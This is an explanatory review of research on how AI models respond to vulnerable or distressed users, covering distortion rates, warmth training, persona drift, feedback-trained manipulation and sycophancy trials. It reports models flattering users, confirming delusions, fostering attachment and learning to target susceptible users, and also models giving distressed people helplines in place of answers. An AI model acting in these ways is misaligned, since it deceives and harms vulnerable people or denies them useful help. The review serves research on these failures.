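Models reply differently to users who seem vulnerable, meaning that something such as a crisis or isolation has left them less able to weigh or resist what an AI says. In real conversations, replies that could mislead someone are more common when the user is in distress. In experiments, adding one sad sentence to a prompt can make some models more likely to get a fact wrong. How much replies change, and whether they get worse, varies widely between models.

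An assistant can respond to Ben's state only if it can read or infer that state from his messages or the product's memory. If he asks only whether to text his ex, he will get much the same answer as anyone else.

Someone in a crisis often needs a different answer from someone who is curious, so a different reply is not necessarily a worse one. The worry is that models give vulnerable users replies that are less accurate, more flattering or less useful.

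### Distortion in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgments or take actions that don't fit their values.

| Kind of distortion | What happens | Severe example |
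|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms or supplies false beliefs | It agrees that there is a government plot |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions to the AI | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely:

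- authority projection, in which the user places the AI's judgment above their own;
- attachment, a strong emotional bond with the AI;
- reliance and dependency, in which the user has trouble functioning without it;
- vulnerability, which ranges from minor stress to an acute crisis.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. It also summarized the behaviour in the conversations, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

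Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier's ratings against human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This standard is lenient, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would miss it only when the human rating was "severe". The first step kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so the study missed at least a tenth of them.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential and over 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

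These figures cover potential effects because the researchers usually couldn't see what happened to the user. Some conversations contained signs of actual effects. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, people had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people would never come back to tell Claude what happened.

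Claude most often contributed to reality distortion by sycophantically validating false beliefs that users already held. It seldom invented them. In one group of conversations, users suspected they were under surveillance, and Claude treated coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most conversations with reality distortion escalated, which fits the belief-confirmation loop that researchers have proposed for delusions. Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages more often stayed steady.

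### Why the link with vulnerability may be inflated

As users seemed more vulnerable, conversations more often had at least moderate potential for distortion and more often showed signs that distortion had occurred. The other three factors showed mostly similar patterns.

This association could arise even if Claude treated everyone alike. People in a crisis ask more about relationships, health and other people's motives, and distortion is more common on those topics than in questions about, say, a syntax error. The definitions also overlap, because Claude can confirm a delusion only if the user has expressed one, and expressing a delusion is itself a sign of vulnerability.

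Using one model to judge both the user and the reply may inflate the link further. Claude Opus 4.5 read whole conversations, so a reply that endorsed a wild theory may have made it quicker to rate the user as vulnerable. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 users are vulnerable, and that the assistant distorts reality in 2% of conversations regardless of who the user is. Vulnerability then makes no difference. But suppose the judge also labels 10% of the other users as vulnerable when it sees a distorted reply:

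| | Labelled vulnerable | Labelled not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 519 | 9,481 |
| Conversations with distortion | 29 | 171 |
| Rate of distortion | 5.6% | 1.8% |

Just 19 mistakes out of 10,000 make distortion look three times as common among vulnerable users. Researchers could reduce this error by having one model rate users from their opening messages alone, so that replies can't influence the rating.

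To find out whether the user's state changed the reply, researchers have to keep the question the same and change only how the user seems to feel. Even perfect ratings would not show this without that comparison.

### Sadness, warmth and wrong answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested models they had trained to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, the largest of which was GPT-4o. Then they asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings or relationship with the model.

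In one example, a user who was feeling down said he thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected him, but the warm model said it was sorry he felt that way and agreed that the Earth was flat.

On plain questions, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap. The warm models were also more likely than the originals to endorse a false belief the user had stated.

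Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any extra training would have lowered accuracy in the same way. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Instructing models to be warm, without extra training, also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the cause. They argue that the proper comparison is with training on the original replies, without any change of tone. They did this with three small models, using a larger set of conversations from the same kind of source. Averaging their published scores across the three models gives:

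| Test | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on warm replies lowered test performance no more than training on the original replies did. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

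This objection is serious but not conclusive. Shi and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and small models may forget more during extra training. The cold versions that kept their accuracy in the earlier study were all much larger models. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations as the earlier study. They didn't test whether sadness widened the gap between models trained on warm replies and models trained on the original ones, which is the finding that matters most for vulnerable users.

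They did study emotional wording separately. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions, before or after the question itself, and gave them to two small models and to versions of those models with further training. The results were mixed:

- The models became more honest, in the sense of contradicting their own beliefs less often under pressure. This happened in all six versions.
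- Accuracy on general knowledge never improved and fell by up to 5 points.
- Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six versions. In the worst case it went from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

Models can also fail distressed users without flattering them. A frightened person who asks a medical question and is given only a helpline number gets a worse answer than a calm person would. Desperate wording produced the largest gains in honesty for one model, but also the largest losses in medical reasoning for two of its three versions. Making a model more careful with distressed people could therefore easily make it less useful to them.

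### Persona drift

Warmth training changes a model before anyone talks to it, but a model's behaviour can also change during a conversation. In persona drift, the model gradually departs from the assistant character its developers trained it to have.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. The researchers instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, and the researchers averaged the activations for each one. They did the same for the model's normal assistant character. Then they subtracted:

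Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the other characters

The further a reply's activations lie along the resulting direction, the more the model resembles its usual assistant self. To check this, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations the opposite way. The models became more willing to give themselves human names and life stories, and when pushed furthest, two of them began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

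To test how the three models behave in ordinary conversations, the researchers had other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own inner experience were among the messages that moved them most.

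The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. These results fit a simpler account at least as well as the slow slide implied by "drift". A model may end up far from its assistant character mainly because the user's messages have become more emotional, and a practical question can bring it back.

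Across many characters, models that were further from the assistant character complied with harmful requests more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance is not harmful in itself. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant character, yet the demon gives more harmful answers.

### What happened when researchers limited the drift

Lu and colleagues then set a minimum position on the axis, a technique they call activation capping:

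new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis, h·v is the model's current position along it and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up by 2 and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. Unlike constantly pushing a model towards the assistant end, this leaves most ordinary replies alone.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. However, that figure comes from prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. The evidence about vulnerable users is a few conversations that the researchers replayed with and without the cap.

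In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from everyone else. Qwen responded, "I will be with you forever," and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With the cap, it still offered support and also suggested contact with other people. In another conversation, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified signs of serious distress. In a third, Qwen encouraged a user who believed he was awakening a conscious AI, and its responses were more measured with the cap.

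These cases show that the method can help, but not how often it would. The researchers replayed the user's messages exactly, although a real person would have reacted to the gentler replies. The three models are also much weaker than the leading ones, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

### Learning to single out susceptible users

A model could also learn to treat vulnerable people differently because doing so earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small model, Llama-3-8B, to get positive ratings from simulated users.

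In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some approved of replies that encouraged them, while others preferred sound advice. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users are of the first kind and that each user approves of only one kind of reply:

| What the model does | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 980 |
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
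| Encourages only the susceptible users | 1,000 |

Training that maximizes user approval will favour treating susceptible users differently if the model can tell them apart from others. Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Testing it with ordinary users would have revealed little wrong, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem.

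Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment made vulnerable users easy to target because the researchers had a model write user descriptions that hinted at gullibility or overdependence. Real people rarely come with such a description. Susceptibility also may not be a stable trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's compliance with manipulative AI output varied with framing, such as appeals to authority or emotion, even on comparable tasks. A model that learned to exploit moments of susceptibility could therefore affect people who don't generally seem gullible.

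The incentive does seem to exist outside the laboratory. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average only when there were signs that people had acted or made judgments against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. People evidently noticed some kinds of harm but not others. (Each rating covers a whole conversation, so people may have liked something else about it.)

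Training doesn't necessarily pass users' preference for distorting replies on to a model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts what people would rate highly and helps to steer training. They had it choose from up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out distortion. The replies it chose contained about as much distortion as the average reply. It did not push Claude towards distorting replies as strongly as users' ratings might have, but it didn't reliably push Claude away from them.

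### Testing models with simulated users

In Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, Claude Sonnet 4 played four people who gradually became attached to a chatbot. They included a 22-year-old student with a homework question and a recently widowed man of 58 who wanted something to do. Each began with an ordinary request and then, over as many as 12 turns, did one of the following:

- treated the chatbot as a person;
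- expressed a growing bond with it;
- relied on it in place of other people;
- did all three together;
- did none of these, as a comparison.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 used the setup's judging instructions to score each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). The averages below come from Claude's scores and include the comparison conversations.

| Model | Average score |
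|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| Older fast Grok | 0.99 |

When the simulated user did all three things together, scores rose significantly above the comparison for six of the eight models, but not for the two Claude models. The increase was 0.85 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.24 for GPT-5. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 Fast told the user to come to it first because it was always available.

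The choice of judge changed the results considerably. Claude gave the lowest score to 52% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to only 9%. By Claude's scores, the worst model encouraged attachment about seven times as much as the best, but by GPT-5.2's scores, only 2.4 times as much. The two judges disagreed about the direction of the effect in 7 of 24 comparisons. However, they ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking is much more reliable than the size of any gap between models, and the Claude models' good results don't simply reflect generous scoring by a Claude judge.

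What simulated users said affected the models' responses much more than who the users were. The models treated the widower and the student fairly similarly when they expressed similar attachment. But Singh and colleagues used only four characters, so they could not rule out a modest effect of age or circumstances.

### How well do simulated users stand for real ones?

Simulated users are useful for comparing models because each model is tested with the same kind of person, but they are a poor guide to how often harm occurs. The users in CoMPASS had instructions to keep escalating even when the chatbot resisted, whereas a real person might back down, change the subject or close the app. But the CoMPASS conversations lasted only 12 turns. Many of the severe cases in Claude's real conversations ran to dozens or even hundreds of exchanges, so a longer test might reveal failures that CoMPASS missed.

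Models also influence each other in conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and found that they moved towards each other's style. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If the same happens in CoMPASS, the simulated user may become more restrained with Claude Haiku and more effusive with Grok, which would exaggerate the difference between the two models. People adapt to a conversation partner too, but nobody has shown that they do so in the same way or to the same degree.

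Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by using three models to play the user, all of which produced the same pattern of drift. People also checked that the conversations seemed natural, but a natural-seeming conversation can still be unusually explicit. Someone who is ashamed of being lonely may only hint at it, and a test in which the user says it directly will make the model's task too easy.

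Researchers could check the method using conversations donated by real users. They could give several models the same opening messages from those conversations, then see whether the models rank in the same order as with simulated users.

### Do newer models respond better?

Newer models are not reliably better with vulnerable users. In CoMPASS, Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same overall as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its replies became encouraging more quickly when the user escalated. Grok 4.1 Fast did somewhat better than its predecessor. These differences are much smaller than the gaps between companies' models. The test covered models that were free to use in April 2026, and most of the companies have since released stronger ones.

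Step-by-step reasoning has not made a clear difference either. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares 11 models with reasoning switched on and off on a measure of "warm restraint." Three models did significantly better with reasoning and none did significantly worse, but the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may not explain the rise. Signs of vulnerability also rose, perhaps because people became more willing to confide in Claude or because different people were giving ratings. The increase in potential for distortion was gradual, whereas a new model would probably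 cause a sudden jump. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell towards the end of the year.

A company could separate changes in the model from changes in its users by replaying the same conversations with vulnerable users through every new version before release. It would need to keep those conversations private, because training a model on them could improve its score without making it safer for other users.

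## Does the user's state matter more than prompts or training?

Experiments that changed only the model have made ordinary people more attached to an AI, more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less satisfied with their social lives. In the studies that tested whether users' traits altered these effects, the traits made only a small difference. But those studies did not test loneliness, current distress or proneness to psychosis, so vulnerable people may still react much more strongly. Some harm probably requires both a susceptible user and an agreeable model, so it is hard to say which matters more.

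### How training can reward agreement

Explanations of a model's behaviour usually start with its training. A model first learns from text that includes both flattery and blunt criticism, so it can produce either. Preference training then makes some kinds of reply much more likely than others. In a common method that Sharma and colleagues describe, developers collect people's preferences between replies, train a preference model to predict them, and adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly.

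The standard formula for a preference model is:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose Ben writes to an assistant that his sister has never cared about him. The assistant could agree (reply A) or ask what she did the last time he was in trouble (reply B). If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the preference model will learn to score A about 0.41 points higher than B.

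In a simplified version of the next step, training changes the odds of each reply:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(score gap / β)

Here β sets how closely the assistant must stick to its earlier behaviour. If it used to give A and B equally often, it will now agree with Ben 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Training can therefore make the assistant agree almost every time, even when raters only mildly prefer agreement.

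By the same arithmetic, the assistant would become candid if 60 raters preferred B, so the result depends on what people reward. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Given the choice, 54.6% wanted to continue with the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

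*The Social Sycophancy Scale* found three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, excitement and obsequiousness (an eagerness to please). Excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Preference training might therefore remove gushing compliments but leave a good deal of uncritical agreement, which is harder for users to notice.

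Companies now train models on examples that fit a written description of how the assistant should behave, as well as on ratings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) tested how far such training carries over to new situations, using older versions of Anthropic's Claude. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

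Less encouragingly, Jack Lindsey, writing for an Anthropic research team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often fails to generalise and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

If so, a user's state could determine whether the training works. An assistant trained to be candid about essays and business plans might still agree with a man who hasn't slept for two days, because few of its training conversations resembled his. This is a guess, since Kutasov and colleagues studied the model's own conduct in dilemmas, not its replies to people in distress.

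### What a prompt can change

Training gives a model many tendencies, and a prompt selects among them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* used conversations in which a model was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers gave the two kinds of conversation clearly different scores, although only the instructions differed.

A user's prompts can outweigh the developer's. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be either more or less "relationship-seeking", which means being warm and personal, expressing feelings and trying to build a bond. Partway through the conversation, a simulated user asked for a different style, such as talking like close friends or acting more like a tool. The models' relationship-seeking scores moved by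 around four points on a scale from 1 to 10.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a firmer method. They found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it while the model was running:

new activations = activations + λ × direction

A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it cooler and more formal. When simulated users made the same requests of the steered model, its score moved by less than 0.25 points. Without steering, Llama changed its behavior in response to these requests about as easily as the other models did.

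These requests were blunt. Ben describes his sister more bitterly each night but never asks his assistant to change its personality, so the model may change less, or more slowly.

### Three ways for a user's state to matter

Two rough equations show where a user's state comes in:

reply = R(training, system prompt, conversation)

outcome = F(replies, amount of use, user's state)

People's psychological state affects whether they use AI and how much. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before their trial, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. The odds of having done so were 11 times as high among people who used AI heavily in general.

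A user's state also affects what they write, and so which replies they get. It then affects how they interpret a reply and what they do about it. If the assistant suggests that Ben's sister may be selfish, he might ignore the suggestion on a good day but block her number on a bad one.

Comparing the effect of a user's state with the effect of prompts counts the same message twice, because what Ben writes is a prompt that reflects his state. If his message leads the assistant to agree with something false, his state, the prompt and the model's training have all contributed, since a calmer Ben would have written something else and a differently trained model would have answered differently. The experiments in which a sad sentence increased errors more in models trained to be warm are evidence that all three matter.

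Researchers can still ask narrower questions, such as whether a system prompt changes the outcome for similar people or whether the same model affects different people differently.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

In the trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation, making nine conditions. System prompts helped make the neutral voice more restrained and the engaging voice more emotionally expressive. Some people talked about whatever they liked, some received a personal topic each day and some received a non-personal one. According to OpenAI, the aim was to find out whether features such as a model's personality cause changes in outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence.

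The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several effects of the conditions:

- People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.
- Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended conversation, but less dependence.
- Non-personal topics went with more dependence among heavy users.

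Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later withdrew that conclusion. The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the conditions, even though both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. This also weakens the first version's finding that an expressive voice reduced dependence mainly among people who were already more dependent.

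The trial compared nine conditions on four outcomes and ran extra tests for heavy users, so a few differences could easily have looked significant by chance. It could also have missed small effects, because each mode had about 327 people and the margin of error on the difference between two modes was about 0.15 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for initial scores.

Differences between users did predict the outcomes. People who chose to talk to the chatbot longer had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted it more, or felt more social attraction to it (roughly, saw it as a possible friend), tended to be more dependent on it and to have more problematic use.

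These results don't show that the user matters rather than the prompt, because the researchers randomized only the conditions and didn't control how long people talked. People who talked for 20 minutes may have differed in other ways from people who talked for 5. For example, a close friend moving away could have increased both use and loneliness.

The researchers did not randomize trust or social attraction either, so selection and reverse causation could have inflated these correlations. Because neither can inflate a difference between randomized conditions, comparing the two is biased against the randomized conditions.

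Researchers could randomly assign some people to use an assistant for 5 minutes a day and others for 30. They can't make someone lonely or trusting for a month, but they could recruit lonely and less lonely people and randomly assign different models within each group. This would show whether a model affects lonely people more, but not whether loneliness is the reason, because lonely people also tend to differ in other ways, such as their health.

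The trial also didn't test training, since everyone used ChatGPT. The system prompts in the trial mainly changed the voice's tone. A prompt that makes a model agree more readily might have a larger effect.

### Steering a model towards friendship

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of Llama with five values of λ, from −1 to +1. Of the 2,028 people who enrolled, 1,996 talked to the model at least once. Conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes and took place every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to debate British politics.

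The trial therefore allows a rare comparison between the effect of the model and the effect of what people talk about. The differences in the table are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model instead of relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics instead of political |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
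| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feeling comfortable confiding in the AI | +2.5 | +6.7 |

The model affected how people saw the AI more than the topic did, but the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. The sizes of these effects depend partly on the study's design, because a wider range of λ or a different alternative to emotional topics would have changed them. Topic is also a poor measure of a user's psychological state, because a participant who has to pick an emotional subject from a list is not in the same position as someone preoccupied with a breakup.

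People who talked to a relationship-seeking model also felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6.0 points. But the model made almost no difference to wellbeing. Its estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10), which rules out all but very small average effects. Emotional topics left people's emotional health slightly worse than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations.

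The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Raters in preference training usually judge a reply on first impression, so a company that trains on their ratings will overestimate how much people will like a warm, personal model after a month.

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future AI companionship peaked at a λ of 0.5, not with the warmest model. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale, so real products may have similar effects. However, steering Llama from a λ of −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, also raised its average sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects in the table may therefore come from the model's agreement with users rather than its friendliness.

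### Sycophantic advice about conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement more directly. The researchers first compared 11 models, now mostly superseded, with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When a Reddit community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

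Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) then ran three experiments, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers used system prompts to instruct the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable.

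The table shows the difference in average answers, on scales from 1 to 7, between people who received support and people who received criticism.

| | Imagined conflict, reply friendly or neutral in style | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | Own conflict, live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

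People also rated the supportive replies as better and trusted the model more, so preference training on such ratings would reward sycophancy. Neither a friendly style nor a label saying the reply came from an AI had a significant effect on how they judged the conflict.

The training was the same in both groups of the live experiment, so the experiment shows that a system prompt alone can affect people's judgment. Together with the null result in the ChatGPT trial, this finding suggests that a prompt matters more when it changes the advice than when it changes the tone of voice.

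The experiments had no neutral model, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. An additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, gives a reason to suspect this. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used a neutral one. Cheng measured different outcomes, but they seem similar enough that a strong effect of flattery alone should have shown up in Ibrahim's study.

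### Sycophancy and close relationships

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day.

People still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. Satisfaction was labelled an exploratory outcome in advance, so that result needs replication.

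The sycophantic AI did not reduce the time people spent with others. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the narrower gap statistically explained 41% of the lower satisfaction, although they did not randomize how understood people felt.

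This could explain how flattery harms someone without giving them any false beliefs. If Ben gets instant understanding from an assistant every night, talking to his sister may seem like more work by comparison. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

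### Did users' traits alter these effects?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether sycophancy affected some people more than others, measuring their demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and familiarity with it. The only trait they highlight as changing sycophancy's effect on people's judgments is a positive attitude to AI. In the first experiment, this attitude strengthened the effect on people's belief that they were right, with an interaction coefficient of 0.30 compared with an average effect of 2.07.

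Seeing the adviser as objective mattered more. In the second experiment, the interaction coefficient for perceived objectivity was 0.72 for people's belief that they were right, compared with an average effect of 1.55. But people could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading the reply, so this is closer to a difference in how they interpreted the reply, not a trait they already had. Agreement may itself have made the adviser seem more objective.

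Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, not just vulnerable people. The experiments support the claim that it affects ordinary people. They don't show that it affects everyone equally, because a short personality questionnaire is a poor measure of acute distress, and people in crisis are unlikely to take part in a paid online study about a low-stakes conflict.

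The experiments could also have missed fairly large differences. In the live conversation, sycophancy's effect on willingness to make amends was −0.49, with a margin of error of about 0.26. If researchers split the sample in half by some trait, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 0.53. Sycophancy could therefore have had three times as much effect in one half as in the other, say −0.74 and −0.25, without the difference being statistically significant.

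Kirk and colleagues used traits differently, as control variables. Their results held after they adjusted for age, income, disability and other characteristics, including whether people started out as sceptics or enthusiasts about human-like AI. This adjustment adds the term c to the equation for use and state, but not the interaction d. It shows that the average effect doesn't depend on a chance imbalance between the groups, but it doesn't show whether enthusiasts became more attached than sceptics.

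In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% of participants increasingly wished to continue even as they liked the AI less, a pattern the researchers consider a possible early sign of dependence. For another 45%, both the wish to continue and liking grew. These groups are rough, because even a tiny fall in liking was enough to put someone in the first group. The figures also do not show which traits or states led people into either group.

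The three-week Replika trial is better evidence that users' initial state matters, because people's wish to connect at the start predicted how human the chatbot seemed to them. But Guingrich and Graziano tested only one product, so they could not tell whether that wish mattered more than the model.

### When harm needs both

Suppose that users are either stable or vulnerable, and that a model is either candid or sycophantic. The table gives invented figures for the share of users who suffer serious harm in a year.

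| | Candid model | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable user | 1% | 2% |
| Vulnerable user | 2% | 12% |

In the regression equation, the baseline risk, a, is 1%. Vulnerability alone adds 1 percentage point, and so does sycophancy alone. Without an interaction, the risk with both would be 3%. The remaining 9 points of the 12% risk are the interaction, d, which applies only when a vulnerable person uses a sycophantic model.

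If the model were candid, the vulnerable person's risk would fall from 12% to 2%, so sycophancy accounts for 10 of the 12 points, or 83%. If the person were stable instead, the risk would also fall to 2%, so vulnerability accounts for 83% as well. The shares add up to 167% because removing either factor also removes the interaction between them, so both calculations count the same 9 points.

The fact that a user was already ill is therefore a poor defence of the model. Of 1,000 vulnerable people, 120 come to harm with the sycophantic model and 20 with the candid one. The other 100 were just as ill to begin with, but would not have been harmed if they had used the candid model.

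The model alone does not explain the harm either. Of 1,000 stable people using the sycophantic model, only 20 come to harm, and 10 of them would have come to harm with the candid one too. Vulnerable people can also come to harm with a better model. Ms. A, the woman who believed she could contact her dead brother, relapsed while using a version of ChatGPT that she found much harder to manipulate.

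A candid model might prevent less harm in practice, because people can switch to another one. If half of the vulnerable users left for a sycophantic competitor, the group's average risk would be 7% instead of 2%, and the candid model would have reduced it by 5 percentage points instead of 10. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment preferred the agreeable AI, so this is a realistic worry.

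### Why "which matters more" has several answers

In the same invented example, suppose that a million people use the sycophantic model and that 1% of them are vulnerable.

| | Harmed with sycophantic model | Harmed with candid model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vulnerable users | 1,200 | 200 |
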